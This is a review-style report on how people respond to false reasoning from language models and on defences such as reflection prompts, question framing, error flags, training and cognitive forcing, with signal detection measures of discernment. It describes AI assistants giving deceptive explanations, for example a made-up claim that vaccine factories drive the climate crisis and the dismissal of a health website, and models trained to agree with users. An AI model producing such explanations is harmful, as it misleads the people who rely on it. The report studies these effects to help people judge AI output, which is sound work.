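# Helping people reject false AI reasoning: reflection prompts, questions, error flags and advance training

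## False machine reasoning and the defences offered to its judges

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions and give reasons in prose that is just as fluent when the answer is wrong. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study how people respond to false machine reasoning and have tried several ways to help them reject it: instructions to reflect, AI systems that ask questions instead of stating conclusions, flags on suspect passages, and training in advance. Any of these can backfire by making people more doubtful in general, so that they reject correct reasoning too.

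Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) describe a plausible hypothetical case in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. A reader sees a headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. She doubts it, searches online without finding a clear answer, and asks an AI assistant. The assistant replies that vaccine makers use lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating mixtures), and that both emit carbon monoxide and so worsen the climate. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either contributes significant greenhouse gas emissions. She would need some knowledge of pharmaceutical manufacturing to recognise this. When she consults a public health website, the assistant dismisses it as too limited for such a complex question and claims to have the support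 of leading climate scientists.

In this report, the judge is the person who must decide whether to accept an AI's answer and the reasoning behind it. A deceptive explanation is reasoning that makes a false conclusion look correct. It need not be intended to fool anyone, since Danry and colleagues point out that such explanations also come from ordinary model errors and from training that rewards a model for agreeing with its users. Accepting AI output that is wrong is called overreliance. If being misled later leads the judge to reject a correct explanation, that is underreliance, and a fair score for any defence has to count both.

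Overreliance is common in recent experiments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. In one condition, the model always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who never learned the right answers adopted its position 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that was always right. Feedback reduced this overreliance, though judges of hard questions seldom get it. Participants who saw the right answer after each conversation followed the always-wrong model 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%.

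In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied judges who cannot check an AI's answers themselves. They gave high school graduates eight problems each from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes, which the participants could follow but mostly could not solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In one condition, a language model argued that each answer was correct, so every wrong answer came with a deceptive explanation. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the correct ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With the one-sided argument, those figures rose to 74.0% and 58.0%.

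Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their results only partly support this. Acceptance rose much more for correct answers than for wrong ones, and with 25 people per condition, the four-point rise for wrong answers could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that the explanations did not help people reject wrong answers.

In the experiments of *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's judgement were less likely to examine the reasoning behind it. Those who missed an error continued to trust the model about as much as participants who had seen reasoning without errors. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written rationales moved participants towards implausible inferences even on questions of everyday common sense, where people should need no help from a machine.

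### Valid and sound arguments

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion, so any argument for a false conclusion has a gap in its logic, a false premise, or both.

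The headline experiment by Danry and colleagues includes a real example of each fault. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lists the explanations that participants read. One true headline reported that President Biden's approval ratings had plummeted in a new poll. The model's argument against it was that political groups had paid for the poll. Even if they had, the ratings could still have plummeted, so the conclusion does not follow. Another true headline reported that Biden had visited US troops in Poland. The model's argument against it was that he had never visited troops there. That would make the headline false, so the logic is valid, but the premise is wrong.

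A judge who checks only the logic will catch the argument about the poll but miss the one about Poland, which takes factual knowledge to catch. The vaccine story has both faults. The emissions are unsupported, and a reader who knows no chemistry could still notice that even real emissions from two manufacturing steps would not make vaccines the *leading* cause of the climate crisis.

Checking the logic can also lead people to reject true claims. In the same experiment, the honest explanation for the Poland headline was that Biden was in Poland in March. Danry and colleagues rightly classed this explanation as invalid, since a president can go to Poland without visiting any troops, but the headline was true. A bad argument does not make its conclusion false, and a judge who forgets this will gradually come to underrely on the AI.

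The terms "valid" and "invalid" also fit everyday explanations only loosely. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* applies them to deductive arguments, which claim to guarantee their conclusions. Inductive arguments claim only to give some grounds for theirs. Much of what a chatbot offers about news or medicine is inductive, so a strict enough logician could call nearly all of it invalid.

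### The headline experiment

The 2025 version of the study covers 589 American participants who gave 11,780 ratings of news headlines. The 2024 version also reports a parallel group who judged trivia, which brings the totals to 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings.

Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), seeing an AI verdict after each rating and having the chance to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either bare verdicts ("This is false") or verdicts with reasons, and everyone saw both right and wrong verdicts. The reasons came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations behind today's, which the researchers prompted to complete either "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". They generated ten candidates per headline, ranked them automatically, and checked the facts and logic by hand. The final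 set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

The coefficients in the main regression add up to these average ratings after the AI's feedback:

| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, no reasons | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with reasons | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict, no reasons | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with reasons | 2.64 | 2.36 |

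Most of the damage comes from the wrong verdict alone, which nearly erases the difference between participants' ratings of true and false headlines. Adding a deceptive explanation moves each rating another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, enough for participants to believe the false headlines more than the true ones. Danry and colleagues report that the explanations' added effect was statistically significant for headlines but not for trivia.

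Deceptive explanations also shifted people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for headlines in the regression table. This comparison was not preregistered, and it probably overstates how persuasive deception is, because an honest verdict will often confirm what people already thought and leave them little to revise.

When the AI argued that a false headline was true, participants believed the headline less if the argument was logically invalid than if it was valid (a coefficient of −0.35 on the five-point scale, p = 0.02). When the AI argued that a true headline was false, validity made no significant difference (p = 0.13). Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed that the AI's verdict did not follow from its reasons, and they infer that teaching logical reasoning would make people more resilient.

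This finding is tentative for two reasons. First, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so participants never saw a valid and an invalid argument for the same claim. The headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" came with an invalid argument, while the one in which Elon Musk offers to buy and then delete Facebook came with a valid one. If people believed the first less, the reason may be the headline rather than the argument. Second, it is unclear which sample was used. According to the text, this analysis includes only people who saw explanations, which would give about 6,000 ratings, but the regression table counts all 11,780, and the averages it implies fit the full sample better. If the full sample was used, roughly half of the ratings come from people who never read the arguments.

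As for teaching logic, the study did not test it. No participant had a lesson of any kind, and Danry and colleagues leave the question to future research. Their other results point both ways:

- Participants who did well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, showed no significant advantage against deceptive explanations. Being reflective by disposition is different from having had training, but this is still mildly discouraging.
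- People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it *more* after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence.
- In an after-the-fact analysis in the 2024 version, GPT-4 estimated how far the public would take each premise to support the AI's verdict. The stronger the apparent support, the further participants moved towards the verdict. How believable the premises seemed had no significant relation to belief.

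That last result, if it holds, suggests that people already respond to whether an argument seems to hang together. It would also mean that a persuader does best by arguing logically from invented facts, which a lesson in logic wouldn't help people detect. GPT-3's arguments had many gaps that an attentive reader could find, and a stronger model's would presumably have fewer. Even a judge who saw through every bad argument would still see the verdict, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points when given without an argument.

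### Four kinds of defence

Lessons in logic belong to a wider family of defences, which differ in when they act.

Training takes place before the judge sees the AI's argument. Besides lessons in reasoning, it includes inoculation, also known as prebunking, in which people study weakened or explained examples of misleading arguments. Training needs no cooperation from whoever runs the AI system, but the judge has to remember it when evaluating the argument.

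Two kinds of defence, question framing and flags, work while the judge is reading. Question framing turns an explanation into a question that the judge must answer. Danry and three co-authors tried this in a 2023 experiment. For the vaccine story, the question might be, "If vaccine factories emit some carbon monoxide, does it follow that they are the leading cause of the climate crisis?" Danry and colleagues caution that a deceptive system could ask misleading questions just as easily. A flag is a mark or message warning that a passage may contain an error, a fallacy or a manipulative tactic. A person or another program has to find the error first, and a flag on a correct passage pushes the judge towards underreliance.

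Judges receive instructions to reflect while they are making a decision. The least demanding is the accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether a claim is true. Cognitive forcing adds a step to the interface, such as a compulsory wait, that makes judges think before accepting advice. Some versions require judges to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

Palod and colleagues also tested a design that doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories. They showed some participants arguments both for and against the AI's answer. Like a flag, this points to possible faults, but it does so whether the answer is right or wrong. These participants accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers and 67.7% of the correct ones, which was fewer wrong answers and more correct ones than people who saw only the answer. Each group again had only 25 people, so the result is promising but not yet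 established.

The defences also differ in the information they give the judge. A reminder to think or a course in fallacies may well help her see the flaw in the argument about who paid for the poll, but neither gives her a way to know whether Biden visited troops in Poland. An error flag could alert her to a mistake about the visit if whoever placed the flag knew the facts.

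## Measuring whether a defence improves judgement

If a trial includes only false AI explanations, a participant who rejects everything will get a perfect score, even though she would also reject every correct explanation. So a rise in the rejection of false explanations from 60% to 75% is not enough to show that a defence works. People may have become better at finding errors, or just more suspicious of AI.

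Researchers do run one-sided trials like this. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes one in which people watched a short video about a manipulative technique, then read a statement that used it and picked the technique from a list. The test included no honest statements, so nobody can tell whether the viewers would have found manipulation in those too.

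Experiments on AI advice also measure overreliance (following wrong advice) more often than underreliance (rejecting correct advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Thirteen reported a rate of overreliance but only eight reported a rate of underreliance, though some of the others covered correct advice in a different way. The review excluded experiments that used only cruder measures, such as how often people agreed with the AI, so the imbalance is probably greater in the wider literature.

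### Four outcomes and two rates

Every decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| False item | Catches the error | Overreliance |
| Correct item | Underreliance | Benefits from the AI |

Measuring judgement requires knowing both how often the judge rejects false items and how often she rejects correct ones. A count of right answers cannot replace these two rates. As *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out, two people can get the same score when one believes everything and the other believes nothing. If half the items are false, both score 50%.

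The simplest way to combine the rates is to subtract the rejection rate for correct items from the rejection rate for false ones, which gives the discernment gap. When judges give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers usually subtract the mean rating of false items from the mean rating of correct ones.

A more careful method comes from signal detection theory. It assumes that each item seems more or less dubious to the judge, who rejects any item that seems dubious beyond some threshold. False items seem more dubious than true ones on average, but the two kinds overlap. A defence can improve the judge's sensitivity, by increasing the difference in how dubious true and false items seem, or change the judge's response bias, by moving the threshold.

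Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average false item and the average correct item:

d′ = z(rejection rate on false items) − z(rejection rate on correct items)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart.

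Response bias, written c, is the judge's general readiness to reject. It is half the *sum* of the same two z-values, so a positive c means she leans towards rejecting and a negative c towards accepting.

Suppose, as an invented example, that judges start out rejecting 60% of false items and 20% of correct ones. Two defences each raise the first figure to 75%:

| | Rejects false | Rejects correct | Gap | d′ | c |
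|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Defence A | 75% | 35% | 40 points | 1.06 | +0.14 |
| Defence B | 75% | 20% | 55 points | 1.52 | −0.08 |

A trial with only false items would rate the two defences as equally good. In fact Defence A only makes people doubt more. Their d′ drops very slightly, and they pay for each extra error caught with an equal rise in the rejection of correct reasoning. Defence B makes them better judges. (Its c rises as well, although nobody has become more doubtful of correct items, because c counts from the midpoint between the two kinds of item and that midpoint has moved.)

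*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* counts recognising true information as a "hit", while other researchers count catching false information as one. The choice does not change d′ but reverses the sign of c, so anyone comparing papers needs to check which definition each one uses.

Real improvements can be much smaller than Defence B's. The trial in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* found a median d′ of 0.40 for people given specific tips, 0.30 for those given general tips and 0.25 for those given none. Only the specific tips differed significantly from no tips.

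In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, the pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.16 for bare answers and 0.44 for answers with one-sided arguments. The groups were small, so this difference could be noise, but measuring only overreliance would have made the one-sided arguments look worse than bare answers.

### When the gap misleads

The gap and d′ lead to the same verdict in the invented example, but they can lead to different ones. Very trusting judges who reject 20% of false items and about 3% of correct ones have the same d′, 1.10, as the judges who reject 60% and 20%, but their gap is only 17 points. A defence that moved judges from the first pattern to the second would more than double the gap without making them any better at telling false items from correct ones.

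Another problem with ratings is that people judging AI explanations can change how they use the scale without changing their opinion of the explanations. Higham and colleagues give an example from essay marking. One of them moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He lowered his marks to fit, although his opinion of the essays had not changed.

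One might hope that such shifts cancel out when researchers subtract one mean from another. Higham and colleagues show that they don't. They modelled people rating true and false news from 1 to 7, with the underlying distance between the two kinds fixed at one standard deviation:

- When people spread their ratings over the whole scale, the difference between the means was 0.997.
- When they demanded more evidence before giving a high rating, it was 1.184.
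- When they mostly gave 1s and 7s, it was 2.180.

A defence that only made people answer more emphatically could appear to double their discernment. The headline experiment by Danry and colleagues used mean ratings, so the size of its differences calls for the same caution. In this kind of model, though, how people use the rating scale can stretch or shrink a difference but cannot reverse it, so it does not explain why people in that experiment came to believe false headlines more than true ones.

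Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false item more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how rejection rates change with the threshold for counting a rating as a rejection. Suppose judges rate their doubt from 1 to 5. The researcher first counts only the 5s as rejections, then the 4s and 5s, then everything from 3 up, and so on. Each threshold gives one point on a graph, with the rejection rate for correct items along the bottom and the rate for false items up the side. The more the curve bows above the diagonal, the larger the area under it and the better the discernment.

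On such a graph, Defence A moves the judges to a different point on almost the same curve, while Defence B moves them to a higher curve. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, the AUC is about 0.78 without a defence, 0.77 with A and 0.86 with B. In the three rating patterns that Higham and colleagues modelled, AUC varied by only 0.019. But AUC requires graded ratings, because a plain accept or reject gives only one point on the curve.

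The choice of measure is part of a dispute over inoculation games. Higham and colleagues found no change in AUC in one experiment that had been reported to improve discernment. But *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, found better discrimination across 33 experiments.

### When is more doubt worth it?

The value of a defence depends on how often the AI is wrong, which d′ and AUC don't take into account. Experimenters often make half the items false. If only 10% are false, the judges in the invented example are right 78% of the time with no defence, because they are right on 60% of the false items and 80% of the correct ones. Defence A lowers their overall accuracy to 66%, while Defence B raises it to 79.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points despite a large improvement in sensitivity.

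A short formula gives the point at which a defence starts to pay. Call the improvement on false items the gain and the damage on correct items the loss, both in percentage points. If p is the share of items that are false, then:

change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

The net change in accuracy is zero when p, the share of false items, equals loss / (gain + loss). The defence improves accuracy if the share is higher than this and reduces it if the share is lower. Defence A gains 15 points on false items and loses 15 on true ones, so it breaks even when half of the items are false. Defence B has no loss, so it helps whenever some items are false.

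This assumes the two errors are equally bad, and often they aren't. If accepting a false conclusion is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the break-even share becomes loss / (k × gain + loss). With 10% of items false, Defence A is worth having only if k is above nine. A pharmacist checking doses might set k that high, especially if rejecting an answer only means looking it up. Someone who would lose useful advice altogether by rejecting an answer probably wouldn't.

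Small trials give rough estimates of gain and loss, so the break-even share is rough too. The formula also assumes that people behave the same way at work, where errors may be rare, as they did in an experiment where errors were common.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people had reached a different answer from the AI, they rejected its wrong advice in 80% of cases, but they also rejected its correct advice in 66% of cases. The first figure alone would therefore overstate how well they could tell wrong advice from correct advice.

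Berger and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, had settled each disagreement. These tiebreakers would have sided against the AI in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong, but with it in 71% of the cases where it was right. Letting people respond to the advice themselves was therefore 33 percentage points more accurate than tiebreaking when the advice was wrong, but 37 points less accurate when it was correct. The two methods would be equally accurate if 53% of the disputed advice were wrong, but the actual share was about 38%. Over all cases, disputed or not, tiebreaking was 4.45 points more accurate.

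The pooled rates imply that both groups were poor at telling good advice from bad, with a d′ of about 0.43 for the people who received advice and 0.48 for the tiebreakers. The groups differed mainly in bias, with a c of about +0.63 for the advised group, which was much too ready to reject advice, and −0.31 for the tiebreakers. A defence that made the advised group more doubtful would have made their decisions worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a formal way to separate what people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad.

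Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, make a similar argument about news. They simulated a score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. Because misinformation is a very small part of what people see, making them reject more of it barely changed the score, while raising their trust in reliable sources increased it much more.

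### How much people already doubt

Whether extra doubt helps also depends on where people start. The largest body of evidence concerns news headlines. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin, 1.12 standard deviations. (This is Cohen's d, a standardised difference between means, and not d′.)

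Pfänder and Altay compared how far the average rating of true news fell short of "completely accurate" with how far the average rating of false news lay above "completely inaccurate". The gap was 0.32 standard deviations larger for true news, so people doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news. In the studies with data on individuals, 59% of participants leaned towards scepticism and 35% towards credulity.

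*Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (2022), an appendix to the work by Acerbi and colleagues, reports that people in experiments accept roughly 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. They therefore reject about 40% of true news, and a defence that simply adds doubt will raise that figure.

However, Pfänder and Altay found this scepticism only for headlines that clashed with participants' politics, with no clear bias for headlines that suited them. Participants were about equally good at separating true from false in both cases. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this "myside bias" as a separate factor, alongside sensitivity and the overall threshold. A single value of c can hide this bias, because a judge may accept welcome conclusions too readily and also reject unwelcome ones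 too readily.

The finding also depends on which headlines researchers choose. Most of the studies took their false news from fact-checking websites. Three American studies instead collected fresh headlines automatically and had people rate them soon after publication. In those, discernment was lower and the bias reversed, with people believing too much. Reading fresh headlines is arguably more like reading an AI's answer, which no fact-checker has looked at.

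People who judge AI reasoning are therefore not necessarily too sceptical already. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who could not solve the problems accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In Berger and colleagues' data, people already had answers of their own and mostly kept them. Pfänder and Altay's advice applies in both settings. They recommend testing every intervention on true items as well as false ones, preferably with signal detection measures, so that a general rise in doubt is not mistaken for better discernment.

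### Why trust ratings and proxy tasks mislead

It is much easier to ask people whether they trust an AI, or found its explanations helpful, than to measure whether they accept the right answers. Another shortcut is a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real decision. One common example is predicting what the AI will say.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment that showed how badly both can mislead. Participants saw photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, wrong on a quarter of the questions, explained its answers either by showing four photographs of meals it classed as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Its errors were easy to see. In one case, it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato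 fries with barbecue sauce.

In the proxy version, 183 participants knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation, but most of them trusted and preferred the AI that showed photographs.

In the real version, people judged the meals themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation, and the preference reversed. Of the 65 participants who saw explanations, 65% trusted the AI that listed ingredients more, and 68% found it more helpful. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the photographs. When the AI was right, the figures were 81% and 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

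A designer who relied on trust or helpfulness ratings from the real task would have chosen the explanations that left people more exposed to error. The proxy task would have led the designer to choose the photographs, but partly by luck, because it showed no difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people with a real decision to make could follow the recommendation without doing so. The sample was small and the AI was a mock-up, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

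If the three-point difference on correct recommendations is real, the break-even formula implies that the photographs lead to more right answers overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 17% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the ingredient lists would lead to slightly more right answers, even though people would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

In a more recent review, Raees and Papangelis also conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her. They make the same criticism of two behavioural measures, the share of answers on which people agree with the AI and the share on which they switch to its answer, because neither accounts for whether the AI was right.

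Accepting correct AI advice can overstate how well a person judges it, because they may already have had the right answer. Many recent experiments therefore collect each person's answer before showing the AI's, and analyse only the cases where the two differ. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and relative self-reliance measures how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collected an initial answer.

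Making judges commit to an answer first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so an experiment that does it in every condition may understate how easily an AI would mislead people who have not yet made up their minds. Buçinca and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task, and the researchers suspect that talking through each decision made them think harder about it.

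## Telling judges to reflect or to decide first

The defences that are easiest to set up try to make the judge use what she already knows, without giving her new information about the AI's answer. They range from a one-line reminder to a rule that she must answer the question before she sees the AI's answer.

### From a reminder to a commitment

An accuracy prompt, which reminds people to consider whether something is true, requires the least of judges. Researchers developed it for social media, where someone scrolling may be thinking about whether a post is funny or makes her opponents look bad rather than whether it is true. A judge who has to decide whether an AI is right should already be thinking about accuracy, so a reminder would probably help her less.

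The evidence is mixed even for misinformation online. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises five studies by Pennycook and colleagues with 7,286 participants. Training helped people identify emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they also received an accuracy prompt. The prompt did not work alone either, according to the original paper's title. The summary does not give separate results for true and false claims.

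An instruction to look for flaws, or to argue the opposite, should change what the judge searches for. Without it, she may look for ways a fluent argument could be right instead of looking for its weakest step. Doctors use a version of this when they rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. The risk is response bias, because people who look for flaws can find them in sound reasoning too. The two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' small trial did not have this effect, but participants were given those arguments instead of having to come up with their own.

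A delay holds back the AI's answer for a fixed time, in the hope that the judge will form a hypothesis while she waits and then check the AI's explanation against it. Nothing makes her do so, and she may spend the time on something else.

Help on request shows the answer only when people click a button. People may engage more with an explanation they asked for. They may also resent unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea, so help on request could in principle also reduce underreliance.

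The most demanding step is to have the judge commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. This prevents anchoring, in which seeing the AI's answer first pulls her own judgement towards it. It also makes any disagreement obvious, which should make her curious about the AI's reasons.

Deciding first also has a drawback. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If a judge who answers first makes the same mistake as the AI, the AI's answer will seem to confirm it. If the AI is right and the judge is wrong, she has a position to defend, which may partly explain why people in Berger and colleagues' data rejected so much correct advice.

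### The experiment that brought cognitive forcing to AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* and tested the three most demanding steps above.

Their 199 American participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four substitutes, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour match for each. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

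Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence level when it was unsure. The forcing designs used the same explanation but added a 30-second wait, a button to request the AI's help, or a required first answer that people could revise. Each participant worked with two designs.

For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the pooled results were:

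| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Buçinca and colleagues do not report results for correct advice alone, so the last row is calculated from the two above it. The AI was wrong on exactly a quarter of the scored questions. With forcing, for example, (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 is about 67. The calculated figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded, adjusted averages.

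On these figures, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. The loss may be due to chance, since nobody has tested whether it is. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than about a fifth of questions. The simulated AI was wrong slightly more often than that, which is why the two designs had almost the same overall accuracy. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, forcing would have reduced accuracy by two to three points.

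Results were weaker for the complete task, which also required finding the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 9%, but it did not significantly reduce how often people adopted the whole of a wrong suggestion (30% without forcing, 26% with it). Over all questions, the share of correct answers did not differ significantly (35% without forcing, 33% with it).

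The three forcing designs did not differ significantly on any measure. The experiment gives no evidence that making people commit to an answer works better than making them wait, though with 199 people spread over six designs, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Someone who never presses the button can match wrong advice only by coincidence, so part of the fall in overreliance may come from seeing less advice rather than judging it better.

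### Dislike and its consequences

According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the averages show a milder pattern. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64), a significant difference. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant.

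The stronger evidence is that participants who trusted or liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. People who trust an AI will follow its errors whatever the interface looks like, so this correlation doesn't necessarily mean that users must dislike a system for it to improve their judgement. But it is another reason not to choose a defence by asking users which one they prefer.

Users' dislike of a system matters if they can stop using it. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate steps that slow them down more readily than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems even when the extra effort improves their decisions.

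### Who benefits?

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helped everyone equally. They used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, a stable trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. They concluded that forcing mostly benefited people high in the trait, so it could widen the gap between those who already do well and everyone else.

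Their figures only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, and both gains were significant. The groups' gains diverged only on the complete task, where the high group rose from 2% to 11% and the low group from 3% to 6%. Only the high group's gain was significant, but that does not show that the groups differ. Showing a difference would require a direct comparison of the two gains, which the paper does not give.

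Without forcing, the people who enjoyed thinking were also more likely to follow wrong advice. They picked the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low group. The low group was no better at catching errors, since its members more often chose a different wrong ingredient (38% of the time, compared with 16% for the high group). Forcing reduced the rate of following wrong advice to 57% in the high group and 37% in the low group, but only the high group's drop was significant.

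Need for cognition may also be a proxy for skill. Across all questions with AI help, people high in need for cognition found the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for those low in it. If people who like thinking also knew more about food, they had more knowledge to use during a pause.

Results from other studies are mixed on how much the trait matters. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition made better decisions with AI support and gained more from explanations that came without a recommendation. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait when they used AI explanations to judge loan applications. Reflective people likewise had no significant advantage in the headline experiment. The trait is therefore a weak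 basis for deciding who needs protection.

### Later tests

Most AI output is now longer than a suggested ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including a news summary and a set of reorganised meeting minutes. Each piece came with the AI's plan, a list of the steps it had followed. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft.

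Participants first rated how ready the output was for use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

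On the flawed drafts, the assumptions group missed errors least often and the what-if group most often, and these two groups differed significantly. On the sound drafts, the control group wrongly found fault most often and the assumptions group least often, but none of those differences was significant. According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but it significantly beat only the what-if group. After correction for multiple comparisons, no exercise did significantly better than the "Proceed" button on either kind of draft.

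Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model to adjust for differences between people and tasks, and its results contradict the raw ones. In the raw results, the assumptions group had the most accurate feedback and flawed drafts were harder to judge than sound ones, but in the model that group had the least accurate feedback and flawed drafts were easier to judge. Both reversals would make sense if the outcome was coded backwards in the model, and the model's results would then favour the assumptions exercise over the control. This is only a guess, and the experiment's result remains unsettled until someone checks the coding.

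The what-if result suggests that it matters what people reflect on. Imagining that an important step fails is different from asking whether the step was right. Interviews with 12 further participants fit this reading. Some said the what-if questions interrupted their thinking, while others said that looking for assumptions gave their checking a structure.

No participants in the 2021 experiment were asked to consider why the AI might be wrong, but Ghosh and colleagues credit it with showing that people rely less on AI when they have to do so. The evidence for telling people to look for flaws in AI advice is therefore weaker than readers of later papers might think.

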